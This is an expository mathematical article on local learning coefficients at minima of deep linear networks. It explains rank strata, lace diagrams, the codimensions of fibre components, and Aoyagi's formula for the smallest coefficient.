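# Learning coefficients of deep linear networks at points with different intermediate matrix ranks

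## What does a learning coefficient measure at a minimum of a deep linear network?

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions, the nonlinear functions that an ordinary network applies after each layer of weights. It only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so at any depth it computes a linear map that a single matrix could also compute. The extra layers change the geometry of learning, because many different settings of the layers have the same product. The minima of the loss form flat valleys that can cross and branch. Ordinary networks have such valleys too, but mathematicians can describe them exactly in the linear case.

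The learning coefficient measures how flat the loss is around a minimum. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. Its exact value is unknown for most neural networks. Deep linear networks are the models most similar to modern networks for which exact values are known. Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024 for the smallest value over all minima, and later work extends the calculation to other minima. Researchers who estimate the coefficient in large networks by random sampling near a trained solution can therefore check their methods on deep linear networks.

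### The loss and its minima

Let the network have N layers and widths d_0 to d_N. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, write its output as W_N…W_1 x, where the layer W_i is a d_i × d_{i−1} matrix. The network has to learn a target map x ↦ Bx from examples whose outputs carry Gaussian noise. The rank r of B is no larger than the smallest width, so some setting of the layers reproduces B exactly. The loss is

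K(W) = ||W_N…W_1 − B||²,

the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the product and the target. It is zero exactly when the product equals B. The set of all weight settings with that property is the fibre of B, "fibre" being the mathematical word for everything that a map sends to one value.

With one layer, the fibre is the single point W_1 = B. With two layers, it is a large set, because replacing W_1 by O⁻¹W_1 and W_2 by W_2O leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix O of the hidden width. These changes of basis can't turn every minimum into every other, because they preserve the ranks of the layers and of products of consecutive layers, and those ranks can differ between minima. Pieces of the fibre with different ranks can meet, and where they do, the fibre usually has no well-defined tangent space.

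The formula for K leaves out the inputs, but in a regression task the error depends on them. Hitchcock and Hoogland average the squared error over an input distribution. Let E be W_N…W_1 − B, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ, which is the covariance matrix when the inputs have mean zero. The averaged loss is then the trace of EΣEᵀ. If all eigenvalues of Σ lie between two positive numbers a and b, this loss lies between aK and bK. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that two losses that bound each other up to constant factors have the same learning coefficient. The noise variance is also a constant factor in the likelihood, so it doesn't affect the coefficient either. The argument requires Σ to be non-degenerate. If the inputs all lie in a proper subspace, the loss doesn't depend on what the network does outside it,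 so the set of minima grows and the coefficient can change.

### The volume law

Choose a minimum w and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss is at most ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and the learning coefficient records how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe to a neighbourhood of one point and obtain

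V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

with a positive constant c, a positive rational number λ and a positive integer m. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, at w, and m is its multiplicity. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly: many weight settings near w are almost as good as w itself. Lau and colleagues also read λ as a description length. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance costs λ more bits to specify the set of acceptable weights.

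In algebraic geometry, λ is called the real log canonical threshold, and conventions for it differ by a factor of two. Lin's threshold for a system of equations is twice the λ of the sum of their squares, so *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) defines the local learning coefficient as half of such a threshold.

Three losses small enough to integrate by hand show what the two numbers respond to.

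Suppose first that K = x_1² + … + x_k², where there may be other coordinates that K does not depend on. The condition K ≤ ε confines the k coordinates to a ball of radius √ε and leaves the others free, so the volume is proportional to ε^(k/2). Therefore m = 1 and λ = k/2, which is half the number of coordinates that K depends on. A one-layer network is of this kind, with one square for each entry of its matrix, so its coefficient is half the number of its parameters.

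For K = x⁴ on a line, the condition K ≤ ε means |x| ≤ ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The minimum is an isolated point, as for x², but the loss is flatter there and the coefficient is half as large, so the dimension of the set of minima does not determine λ. A two-layer network of width one with target 0 would have this loss if its two weights had to be equal. The weights in a deep linear network are independent, which is the remaining case.

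With independent weights x and y the loss is (xy)². The fibre consists of the two coordinate axes. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the condition K ≤ ε means |xy| ≤ √ε, and integration gives the area

4√ε (1 − ½ log ε).

For small ε, the logarithm dominates the 1 in the bracket, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin. At any other point on the axes, only one weight is zero and K behaves like a constant times a single square, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The crossing of the two axes therefore adds a logarithmic factor but does not change the exponent. A chain of N width-one layers with target 0 has λ = 1/2 and m = N at the origin, by Lin's rule for products of functions in separate variables. If the target is 1, the two-layer fibre is the hyperbola xy = 1, which has no crossing, and m = 1 everywhere on it.

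### Four general facts

Integrating by hand is impractical for matrices of realistic size. Four facts can replace much of this integration. They hold for any nonnegative loss that is analytic (locally the sum of a power series).

The local learning coefficient λ is at most half the local codimension of the set of minima. Codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set, and where several irreducible components of the fibre meet, it is computed from the component of largest dimension. *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) lists this bound among the basic properties of the threshold. Since K is zero on the fibre and nowhere negative, its first derivatives vanish there, so at distance t from the fibre K is at most a constant times t². All weights within a distance of order √ε therefore have loss of order ε or less. A tube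 of that radius around a component of codimension C has volume of order ε^(C/2), so V(ε) shrinks no faster than ε^(C/2). For some losses, such as x⁴, λ is strictly below the bound. Codimension is largest at an isolated minimum, where it equals the number of parameters, so λ never exceeds half that number. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) takes this general bound from Watanabe.

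If the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of K, has rank h at the minimum, then λ is at least h/2. To see this, note that a smooth invertible change of coordinates brings K near the minimum into the form x_1² + … + x_h² + g, where g is nonnegative and depends only on the remaining coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that such changes of coordinates do not alter λ. Since g is nonnegative, the h squares sum to at most ε wherever K ≤ ε, so V(ε) is at most of order ε^(h/2). For a deep linear network, h is easy to compute at a given point because it is the number of independent directions in which the product W_N…W_1 moves, to first order, when the layers change slightly. Where h equals the local codimension, the lower and upper bounds coincide and λ = h/2. At the point where all layers are zero and N is at least 2, the Hessian is zero and the lower bound is only λ ≥ 0.

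λ is lower semicontinuous, meaning that when a sequence of minima converges to another minimum, λ can stay the same or drop in the limit but cannot jump up. Any ball around the limit point contains small balls around nearby members of the sequence. The larger ball holds at least as much low-loss volume as any of these small balls, so its low-loss volume cannot shrink faster. This matters for a condition that Lau and colleagues impose when they connect the LLC with Bayesian statistics, that no other minimum in the chosen ball has a lower coefficient than its centre. A small enough ball always meets this condition, but a ball of fixed size can fail it by reaching a more degenerate part of the fibre. The low-loss volume in the ball then shrinks at that part's rate instead of the centre's.

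The global learning coefficient of the model is the minimum of the local ones. Lin's proof covers a compact parameter region with finitely many small neighbourhoods. The total low-loss volume lies between the largest of the local volumes and their sum, so the volume with the smallest exponent dominates as ε goes to zero. If several points share that exponent, the highest multiplicity among them determines the power of the logarithm. The space of all weight matrices is not compact, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi point out that for a general analytic loss on such a space, the local coefficients may have an infimum that no point attains. For polynomial losses such as K, some point does attain it. The coefficient at any minimum is therefore an upper bound on the global one. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) uses this bound by computing λ at a smooth minimum, where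 the calculation is easy, and then looking for a smooth point with a lower value.

### One number for the model, several for its minima

A two-layer network with all widths equal to 2 and target B = 0 has eight weights, few enough to apply the bounds by hand. Near the minimum where W_1 is zero and W_2 is the identity, W_2 stays invertible, so the product is zero only if all four entries of W_1 are zero. The local codimension is therefore 4. The Hessian also has rank 4, because changes in W_1 move every entry of the product. The bounds therefore give a coefficient of 2 at this minimum (derived, meaning calculated from published results rather than quoted from them).

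Now let W_1 have a single 1 in its top left corner and W_2 a single 1 in its bottom right corner, with zeros elsewhere. The product is again zero, and so is the loss. Small changes in W_2 change the first column of the product, and small changes in W_1 change its second row. Together these cover three of the four entries, so the Hessian has rank 3. At every minimum near this point, both layers have rank 1. Such a W_1 has three degrees of freedom, and a W_2 that annihilates its image has two more. The fibre is therefore five-dimensional, with codimension 3, and the coefficient is 3/2 (derived).

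The difference matters in Bayesian statistics because of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data averaged over all parameters according to a prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, and Bayesian model comparison favours the model with the lower one. Lau and colleagues apply the same quantity to the neighbourhood of one minimum w. For n examples, under the technical conditions of singular learning theory and with a prior that is positive at w, the local free energy is

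n L_n(w) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

up to a random term that stays bounded, where L_n(w) is the average training loss (the negative log-likelihood) at w. The volume law explains the middle term. Weights whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the average, so what remains after the factor for the fit is roughly the volume V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. In a regular model, where the parameters are identifiable and the loss is locally quadratic, λ is half the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to the familiar Bayesian information criterion. In a singular model λ takes over the role of the parameter count.

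For the zero-target network, the posterior weight near the second minimum thus grows relative to that near the first by a factor of order n^(1/2), which for 10,000 examples is 100 times an unknown constant (derived). The global learning coefficient does not reflect this competition, because it governs the free energy of the whole model, whose leading term comes from the most degenerate minima. For this network, the formula of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi gives a global coefficient of 3/2 (derived). Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, accordingly call the global and local coefficients conceptually distinct. A correct LLC measurement of 2 at the first minimum would look one third too high if it were compared with the global coefficient.

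## How do the ranks of partial products divide the minima into strata?

The two minima of the 2×2 zero-target network differ in their layer ranks, which are 0 and 2 at one minimum and 1 and 1 at the other. In deeper networks, layer ranks alone do not distinguish all the cases. Suppose that three 2×2 layers all have rank 1 and that their product is zero. Then W_2W_1 may be zero, or it may have rank 1 while W_3 maps the image of W_2W_1 to zero. Telling these minima apart also requires the ranks of the partial products, which are the products of consecutive layers.

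We number the spaces from 0 to N, so that space i is R^{d_i}, space 0 is the input space and space N is the output space. For i < j, let r_ij be the rank of the partial product W_j…W_{i+1}, which maps space i to space j, and set r_ii = d_i. The table of these numbers is the rank pattern of the weight setting. Its corner entry r_0N equals the rank r of the target everywhere on the fibre, but the ranks of the other partial products can vary. A stratum is the set of points of the fibre with a given rank pattern.

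Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2024), in *The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks*, call this division the rank stratification. They show that every stratum is a smooth manifold and derive its dimension. They build on a paper by Trager, Kohn and Bruna, who began studying the fibres because of their role in the critical points of the training loss. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi arrive at the same strata through quiver theory, which studies vector spaces connected by linear maps along the arrows of a graph. The graph of a deep linear network is a chain of N arrows, one of the simplest cases, and much of what follows was known for such chains long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

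### Points with the same ranks

Changing the basis of each space by an invertible matrix P_i of size d_i replaces every layer W_i by P_iW_iP_{i−1}⁻¹. In a product of consecutive layers the inner matrices cancel, so W_j…W_{i+1} becomes P_j(W_j…W_{i+1})P_i⁻¹ and keeps its rank. Changes of basis therefore preserve the rank pattern. Conversely, if two weight settings have the same pattern, some change of basis turns one into the other. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi deduce this converse from a theorem of Gabriel on quivers, but elementary linear algebra is enough.

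We can choose bases in which every layer sends each basis vector either to another basis vector or to zero. Start with any basis of space 0. Suppose we have such bases up to space j. Their vectors form chains, each starting in some space and following the images of its first vector through the layers. Take the chains that reach space j, oldest first, and apply W_{j+1} to their last vectors. If the image of a chain's last vector is linearly independent of the images of the older chains, the chain continues. Otherwise the image is a linear combination of the older images. Subtracting the same combination of older chains from this one produces a chain that W_{j+1} sends to zero, so the chain ends in space j. The subtraction also works in the earlier spaces, because the older chains are present wherever the younger one is. The images of the continuing chains are independent, so we can add new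 vectors to complete them to a basis of space j+1. Each new vector starts a new chain.

A lace diagram is a picture of the result. It has one column of dots for each space, with d_k dots in column k for the basis vectors, and a line from a dot to the next column wherever a layer sends that basis vector to another one. A lace is a complete chain from its first column i to its last column j. An isolated dot is a lace with i = j. The minimum of the 2×2 network at which both layers have rank 1 has this diagram:

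```
column:   0     1     2

          •-----•     •
          •     •-----•
```

The upper lace on the left is an input direction that W_1 preserves and W_2 sends to zero. The lower lace on the right starts in the hidden space, so it cannot transmit anything from the input. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya call such a collection of intervals a barcode, a term from persistent homology, which uses the same decomposition to analyse the shape of data.

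Let m_ij be the number of laces from column i to column j. The partial product from space i to space j has rank equal to the number of laces that pass through both columns, so r_ij is the sum of m_kl over all k ≤ i and l ≥ j. To recover the counts from the ranks, start with the r_ij laces that pass through columns i and j. Subtract those that also reach column j+1 and those that also pass through column i−1, then add back the laces that do both, since the subtraction removed them twice:

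m_ij = r_ij − r_{i,j+1} − r_{i−1,j} + r_{i−1,j+1},

where any rank with an index below 0 or above N counts as zero. The rank pattern thus determines how many laces of each kind there are, and these numbers determine the diagram up to the order of the dots in each column. Two weight settings with the same pattern have the same standard form, and going from one setting to the standard form and back to the other gives the required change of basis.

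If both settings lie on the fibre of B, the change of basis must also satisfy P_NBP_0⁻¹ = B. It may have to act on the input and output spaces as well as the hidden ones, because changing only the hidden bases leaves the kernel of W_1 and the image of W_N fixed, and these can differ between two points of one stratum. In the 2×2 example with both ranks equal to 1, the kernel of W_1 can be any line in the input plane.

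The local learning coefficient is therefore constant on each stratum. Let a change of basis with P_NBP_0⁻¹ = B carry the minimum w to the minimum w′. If E = W_N…W_1 − B is the error at a point near w, the error at the corresponding point near w′ is P_NEP_0⁻¹, so each loss is at most a constant times the other. Constant factors and invertible changes of coordinates do not affect the volume law's exponents, so w and w′ have the same λ and the same multiplicity m (derived). The same argument applies to two different targets of the same rank, B and P_NBP_0⁻¹, so the coefficient at a minimum depends only on its rank pattern. Hitchcock and Hoogland rely on this when they apply random changes of basis to generate test points with known coefficients.

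### Which patterns occur

Not every table of numbers is the rank pattern of a network. The counts m_ij cannot be negative, and this is the only restriction. If all of them are non-negative whole numbers, one can draw a diagram with these counts, and its lines define matrices of zeros and ones with the required ranks. Written in terms of ranks, the condition m_ij ≥ 0 for 0 < i ≤ j < N is

r_ij + r_{i−1,j+1} ≥ r_{i,j+1} + r_{i−1,j},

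which is Frobenius's inequality for the rank of a product of three matrices. For i = j it reduces to Sylvester's inequality: the rank of W_{j+1}W_j is at least the sum of the two layers' ranks minus d_j.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give an example with widths 5, 6, 5 and 6 in which W_2 has rank 3, W_3 has rank 4 and W_3W_2 has rank 2. Lowering the rank of W_3W_2 to 1 would make m_22 equal to 5 − 4 − 3 + 1 = −1. No such network exists, because W_3 has a one-dimensional kernel and so can remove at most one dimension from the three-dimensional image of W_2.

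The number of rank patterns is finite for any widths, so every fibre has finitely many strata. For two 2×2 layers with product zero, the fibre has six strata, one for each pair of ranks whose sum is at most 2. For three 3×3 layers with product zero, it has 77 (derived).

### How the strata fit together

The smallest fibre with pieces of different dimension comes from a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and the target zero, an example in Shewchuk and Bhattacharya's *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*. The network has three weights, two in W_1 and one in W_2. The product is zero on the plane where W_2 is zero and on the line where W_1 is zero, and these meet at the origin. The three strata are the origin, the line without the origin and the plane without the origin. The origin lies in the closure of both other strata, meaning that points of either can come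 arbitrarily close to it.

One stratum lies in the closure of another exactly when each of its ranks is less than or equal to the corresponding rank of the other. The "only if" direction is straightforward. A matrix has rank at most s when the determinants of all its (s+1)×(s+1) submatrices are zero, and limits preserve this condition. The ranks of the partial products can therefore fall in the limit of a convergent sequence of weight settings, but they cannot rise.

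The other half, that one stratum lies in the closure of another whenever the ranks allow it, is harder to prove. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi credit the theorem to Abeasis and Del Fra, who proved it in 1980 for the sets of all matrix tuples with a given pattern, whatever their product. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya prove the version for the strata of a single fibre. They show that if each entry of one valid pattern is at most the corresponding entry of another, a sequence of elementary changes to the barcode leads from the first pattern to the second through valid patterns only, and that an arbitrarily small movement of the weights along the fibre can produce each change. They report that finding this sequence was by far the hardest part of the proof.

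The rule implies that each stratum lies either entirely inside the closure of another stratum or outside it. It also implies that every fibre has one lowest stratum, on which all partial products have rank r. No partial product can have a smaller rank, because the whole product has rank r, so this stratum lies in the closure of all the others. The local learning coefficient cannot jump up in a limit, so it stays the same or falls from a stratum to any other stratum in its closure, and it reaches its minimum over the fibre on the lowest stratum.

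### The dimension of a stratum

The lace diagram also gives the codimension of a stratum. Consider first the set of all weight settings with a given pattern, whatever their product. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that its codimension is the sum of the products

m_ij m_uv over all i, j, u, v with i < u ≤ j+1 ≤ v.

This is the number of pairs of laces in which the second lace starts and ends later than the first, with no empty column between them.

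Each contributing pair corresponds to a way of raising a rank. The first lace ends in column j because W_{j+1} sends its last vector to zero. If W_{j+1} instead sends that vector to a small multiple of the second lace's vector in column j+1, then after a change of basis the diagram has a lace from i to v and another from u to j in place of the original two, or just one lace from i to v if u = j+1. Partial products that start in columns i to u−1 and end in columns j+1 to v gain one rank, so the weights leave the stratum. If a pair does not meet the condition, either the second lace has no dot in column j+1, or changing W_{j+1} this way leaves the diagram the same after a change of basis. The formula follows from a lemma of Voigt, which identifies the directions transverse to the set with a vector space of this dimension.

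For a fixed target B of rank r, the codimension is larger because the weights must produce B itself rather than any matrix of rank r. The d_N × d_0 matrices of rank r form a set of dimension r(d_0 + d_N − r). Changes of basis in the input and output spaces map each stratum over one target to the corresponding stratum over any other target of the same rank, so corresponding strata have the same dimension. The codimension in weight space of a stratum of the fibre of B is therefore the sum over pairs of laces plus r(d_0 + d_N − r).

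We can check the codimension count against a two-layer example by Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, which has widths 4, 6 and 5, 54 weights and a target of rank 1. On the lowest stratum, one lace runs through all three columns, leaving 3 isolated dots in the first column, 5 in the second and 4 in the third. Only isolated dots in neighbouring columns form contributing pairs, so there are 3·5 + 5·4 = 35 pairs. The target adds 1·(4+5−1) = 8, so the codimension is 43 and the dimension is 54 − 43 = 11. At the other end, the stratum on which W_1 has rank 3 and W_2 has rank 4 has 11 contributing pairs, codimension 19 and dimension 35. Both dimensions match those listed by Shewchuk and Bhattacharya.

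That fibre has 17 strata. Three are maximal in the closure order, meaning that they lie below no other stratum. In these, the ranks of W_1 and W_2 are (2, 5), (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the dimensions are 34, 35 and 34 respectively. The closures of the maximal strata are the irreducible components of the fibre, which are closed pieces that are not unions of two smaller closed algebraic pieces. So we can find the components of any fibre by finding its maximal rank patterns.

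With real weights, an irreducible component may be disconnected after we remove its lower strata. If all widths are equal and the target is invertible, every layer is invertible and the fibre is a single stratum. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya note that this stratum consists of 2^(N−1) separate sheets, which differ in the signs of the layers' determinants. Changes of basis with negative determinants map these sheets onto one another, so they all have the same learning coefficient.

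There is no known general description of the maximal patterns for arbitrary widths. Koncki and Rimányi (2025), in *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*, call describing all components "an ambitious problem" and describe only the largest ones. In Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's examples, the number of components depends on the widths and their order. Two layers with two inputs, two outputs and target zero have three components if the hidden width is 2, two if it is 3, and only one if it is 4, because the hidden space is then wide enough for both layers to have full rank while the image of the first stays inside the kernel of the second. Widths 2, 3, 2 give two components, while widths 2, 2, 3 give three.

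### The components for equal widths

When all widths equal d, the maximal patterns have a simple description. The following argument gives all the components in this case (derived). Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use most of it to find the largest ones.

We first draw the lace diagram with horizontal lines only. Columns k−1 and k both have d dots, so at layer k, d − rank W_k laces end in column k−1 and the same number begin in column k. Each new lace can therefore be placed in a row where an old one has just ended. The diagram then has d rows, and a row has a gap at layer k if no line connects its dots in columns k−1 and k.

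Since the product has rank r, exactly r rows have no gap, and each of the remaining δ = d − r rows has at least one. If a row has two or more gaps, filling one of them raises some ranks, lowers none and leaves the row incomplete, so the product keeps its rank. Therefore, on a maximal stratum, each of the δ incomplete rows has exactly one gap.

Let e_k be the number of gaps at layer k. These are the rank drops of the component, non-negative whole numbers with

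e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N = δ.

Layer k has rank d − e_k. The partial product W_j…W_{i+1} has rank d − (e_{i+1} + … + e_j), because a row connects column i to column j unless its gap is at one of layers i+1 through j.

Every choice of rank drops with this sum does give a component. Suppose that the pattern with drops e_1,…,e_N were at most the pattern with drops f_1,…,f_N in every entry. Comparing single layers gives d − e_k ≤ d − f_k, hence e_k ≥ f_k for every k. Both lists add up to δ, so they must be equal. No two of these patterns are comparable. Any pattern that is not maximal lies below a maximal one, and all maximal patterns are of this form, so none of the patterns in the list can lie below another pattern. The number of components is therefore the number of ways to distribute δ drops over N layers:

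(δ+N−1 choose N−1).

It does not depend on d and r separately. For five layers of width 10 and target zero it is 1,001.

The same argument gives a test for maximal strata that uses only the ranks of the individual layers. The total number of gaps in the diagram is the sum of d − rank W_k over all layers. This sum is at least δ at every minimum, with equality exactly on the maximal strata (derived). On the other strata, the layers together lose more rank than the target requires, and a small movement along the fibre can restore some of the lost rank.

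For the codimension, note that a row with its gap at layer k consists of a lace from column 0 to column k−1 and a lace from column k to column N. There are e_k laces of each kind. A left-hand lace that ends before layer k and a right-hand lace that begins after layer l form a contributing pair when l ≤ k. No other pairs contribute, and complete rows never do. The codimension before the target's term is the sum of e_ke_l over all l ≤ k, which is

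(δ² + e_1² + … + e_N²)/2.

Koncki and Rimányi give a codimension formula for zero products of arbitrary widths, which reduces to this one for equal widths. When the widths differ, their formula also applies to some ways of distributing the drops that do not give components. For widths 2, 3, 2, placing both drops at the first layer gives W_1 = 0, which has codimension 6. This set is not a component, because W_2 has a kernel of dimension at least 1, so W_1 can move away from zero without changing the product.

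With the target's term r(2d − r) = d² − δ², the full codimension of a component for equal widths is

d² − (δ² − e_1² − … − e_N²)/2.

A component's codimension is d² when all the rank drops occur at one layer and smaller when they are spread over several. The largest components are those with the most evenly spread drops, and half their codimension is the global learning coefficient in Aoyagi's formula.

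A first check is the case of two 2×2 layers whose product is zero. Here δ = 2, and the possible rank drops (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) give three components of codimension 4, 3 and 4. The first two values match the local codimensions found by hand at the two minima of this network. The third component is the same as the first, but with W_2 zero instead of W_1. The earlier diagram belongs to the (1,1) component, and its three contributing pairs give the codimension of 3.

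### Three 3×3 layers with product zero

With three layers of width 3, the weight space has 27 dimensions. When the target is zero, δ = 3 and r = 0, so the target adds nothing to the codimension. There are ten ways to distribute three rank drops over three layers, and the table lists the resulting components with the ranks at a typical point of each (derived).

| Rank drops (e_1, e_2, e_3) | rank W_1 | rank W_2 | rank W_3 | rank W_2W_1 | rank W_3W_2 | Codimension |
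|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

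On the largest component each layer removes one dimension, so its diagram has one gap in each row and one at each layer:

```
column:   0     1     2     3

          •     •-----•-----•
          •-----•     •-----•
          •-----•-----•     •
```

We can confirm its dimension by counting free parameters. A 3×3 matrix W_1 of rank 2 has 8 degrees of freedom. W_2 also has rank 2, but its kernel is a line that must lie in the image of W_1, which is a plane. This removes one degree of freedom and leaves 7. The image of W_2W_1 is then a line that W_3 must send to zero, so W_3 has 6 degrees of freedom. The total is 21, so the codimension is 6. On the component with drops (2,1,0), W_3 is invertible and has 9 degrees of freedom, W_2 has 8, and W_1 has 3 because its three columns must lie in the one-dimensional kernel of W_2. The total is 20, so the codimension is 7. The last three components each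 require one layer to be zero and leave the 18 entries of the other two free.

The other 67 strata lie in the closures of these ten maximal ones, often of several at once. For example, suppose W_1 is zero, W_2 has rank 2 and W_3 is invertible. The stratum of such a point has codimension 10, nine for the entries of W_1 and one for the determinant of W_2. By the closure rule, the components through the point are those with ranks at least as large in every column of the table. These are the components with drops (3,0,0) and (2,1,0), which have codimensions 9 and 7, so the local codimension is 7. If W_2 becomes invertible while W_1 stays zero, the point leaves the codimension-7 component and the local codimension rises to 9. All ten components meet at the origin, where the local codimension is 6.

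## What is the smallest learning coefficient, and how does it depend on width, depth and rank?

The local learning coefficient λ reaches its minimum over the fibre on the lowest stratum, where every partial product has rank r. For a zero target, this stratum is a single point, the origin of weight space. The general bounds are wide there. For three 3×3 layers, they only place λ between 0 and 3. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found the exact value for two layers in 2005, and Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers in 2024, in *Neural Networks*.

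Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, considers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and a Bayesian learner's predictions, averaged over training sets of n examples. If this error has an asymptotic expansion, it is approximately λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n), where λ is the smallest learning coefficient. A regular model with p parameters has λ = p/2, so to leading order a deep linear network generalises like a regular model with 2λ parameters.

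### A calculation by blow-ups

By Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, substitutions can turn the loss near any minimum into a product of powers, u_1^(2k_1) u_2^(2k_2)…, times a factor that is never zero. The Jacobian, which measures how the substitution stretches volumes, becomes another such product, u_1^(h_1) u_2^(h_2)…. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, defines the learning coefficient λ as the smallest of the ratios (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all the coordinate systems the substitution requires. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one system that share this ratio.

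The usual substitution is a blow-up, which uses one coordinate, u, for the overall size of a block of variables and the other coordinates for their proportions. For two 2×2 layers with product zero, one blow-up is enough to find λ at the origin (derived).

Write W_1 = uW_1′, where one entry of W_1′ equals 1. Suppose that this is the top left entry, since the other three cases differ only in labelling. The first row of W_1′ is then (1, b) and the second is (c, e), and the Jacobian is u³. If v and q are the columns of W_2, the columns of W_2W_1′ are v + cq and bv + eq. Now use p = v + cq as a coordinate vector in place of v, and t = e − bc in place of e. The two columns become p and bp + tq. Subtracting b times the first column from the second changes the loss only by bounded factors, so the loss is comparable to

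u²(|p|² + t²|q|²).

The coefficient of a product of functions of separate variables is the smallest of their coefficients. Aoyagi proves that the coefficient of a sum of non-negative functions of separate variables is the sum of their coefficients. The two squares in p contribute 1. The factors t² and |q|² have coefficients 1/2 and 1, so their product contributes 1/2, and the bracket has coefficient 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The factor u², together with the Jacobian u³, gives (3+1)/2 = 2. The coefficient λ at the origin is the smaller of these two values, 3/2.

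The same step works for two layers of any widths with product zero. The number t then becomes a matrix T with one row and one column fewer than W_1, and q becomes a matrix Q with one column fewer than W_2. The loss is comparable to u²(|p|² + ||QT||²), and ||QT||² is again the loss of a two-layer network with zero target. We can therefore repeat the step until no rows or no columns remain. At each stage u contributes half the number of entries in the matrix that we blow up, and the squares in p add d_2/2 to everything that comes later. The coefficient at the origin is the smallest of the numbers

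((d_0 − k)(d_1 − k) + kd_2)/2, for k = 0, …, min(d_0, d_1)

The numerator is the codimension of the set of minima at which W_1 has rank k and W_2 sends the image of W_1 to zero. So for two layers and a zero target, the smallest learning coefficient is half the codimension of the fibre.

Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem gives this minimum in closed form and covers every rank. It takes a simple shape in the reduced widths x = d_0 − r, y = d_1 − r and z = d_2 − r. If none of them exceeds the sum of the other two, then

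λ = r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 + (2xy + 2yz + 2zx − x² − y² − z²)/8,

with an extra 1/8 when x + y + z is odd. If one reduced width does exceed the sum of the other two, it drops out, and half the product of the other two replaces the second term.

### Aoyagi's theorem for any depth

With more layers there are more reduced widths c_i = d_i − r, one for each of the N+1 spaces, and again the largest may drop out. Sort them so that c′_0 ≤ c′_1 ≤ … ≤ c′_N. Start with the two smallest and add the next one, as long as the sum of all the chosen widths, including the new one, is at least the new width times the number of chosen widths minus one. Stop at the first width that fails this test. The chosen widths are the relevant ones. Let ℓ be their number minus one and S their sum. Let M be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (M−1)ℓ, which lies between 1 and ℓ. Aoyagi states the theorem of 2024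 as

λ = r(d_0 + d_N − r)/2 + a(ℓ−a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

where Q is now the sum of the squares of the relevant reduced widths. Repeated blow-ups provide the proof. If r equals the smallest width, one reduced width is zero and only the first term remains.

A wide enough hidden layer has no effect on λ. If every hidden width is at least d_0 + d_N − r, the formula reduces to d_0d_N/2 (derived), which is half the number of entries in the target matrix and the same coefficient as a one-layer network.

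Aoyagi also treats networks with a bias vector at each layer. Together, the biases shift the output by one constant vector, which can replace the last layer's bias as a coordinate. The constant vector's d_N entries enter the loss as separate squares, so λ rises by d_N/2 and the multiplicity stays the same.

### Half the codimension of the fibre

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found Aoyagi's formula complicated and began their work in order to understand it. They calculated the codimension of the fibre by other means, without any reference to learning coefficients, and then compared their formula with hers. After a translation of the notation, one is exactly twice the other:

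λ = codim(fibre)/2.

General theory gives only the inequality λ ≤ codim/2. For deep linear networks of any depth, equality is proved by comparing Aoyagi's formula for λ with the codimension. This proof does not explain why the low-loss volume around the most degenerate minima shrinks no more slowly than around a smooth point of the largest component. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because of this equality, and they expect it to hold locally too. The inequality does hold locally, with λ at most half the local codimension, so every point on a largest component has the smallest learning coefficient.

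Their method for the codimension is a quadratic integer program, a minimisation over whole numbers. For a zero target, sort the widths so that d′_0 ≤ d′_1 ≤ … ≤ d′_N, and choose non-negative whole numbers e_1, …, e_N with sum d′_0 that minimise

Σ e_i(e_j + d′_j − d′_{j−1}), summed over all 1 ≤ j ≤ i ≤ N.

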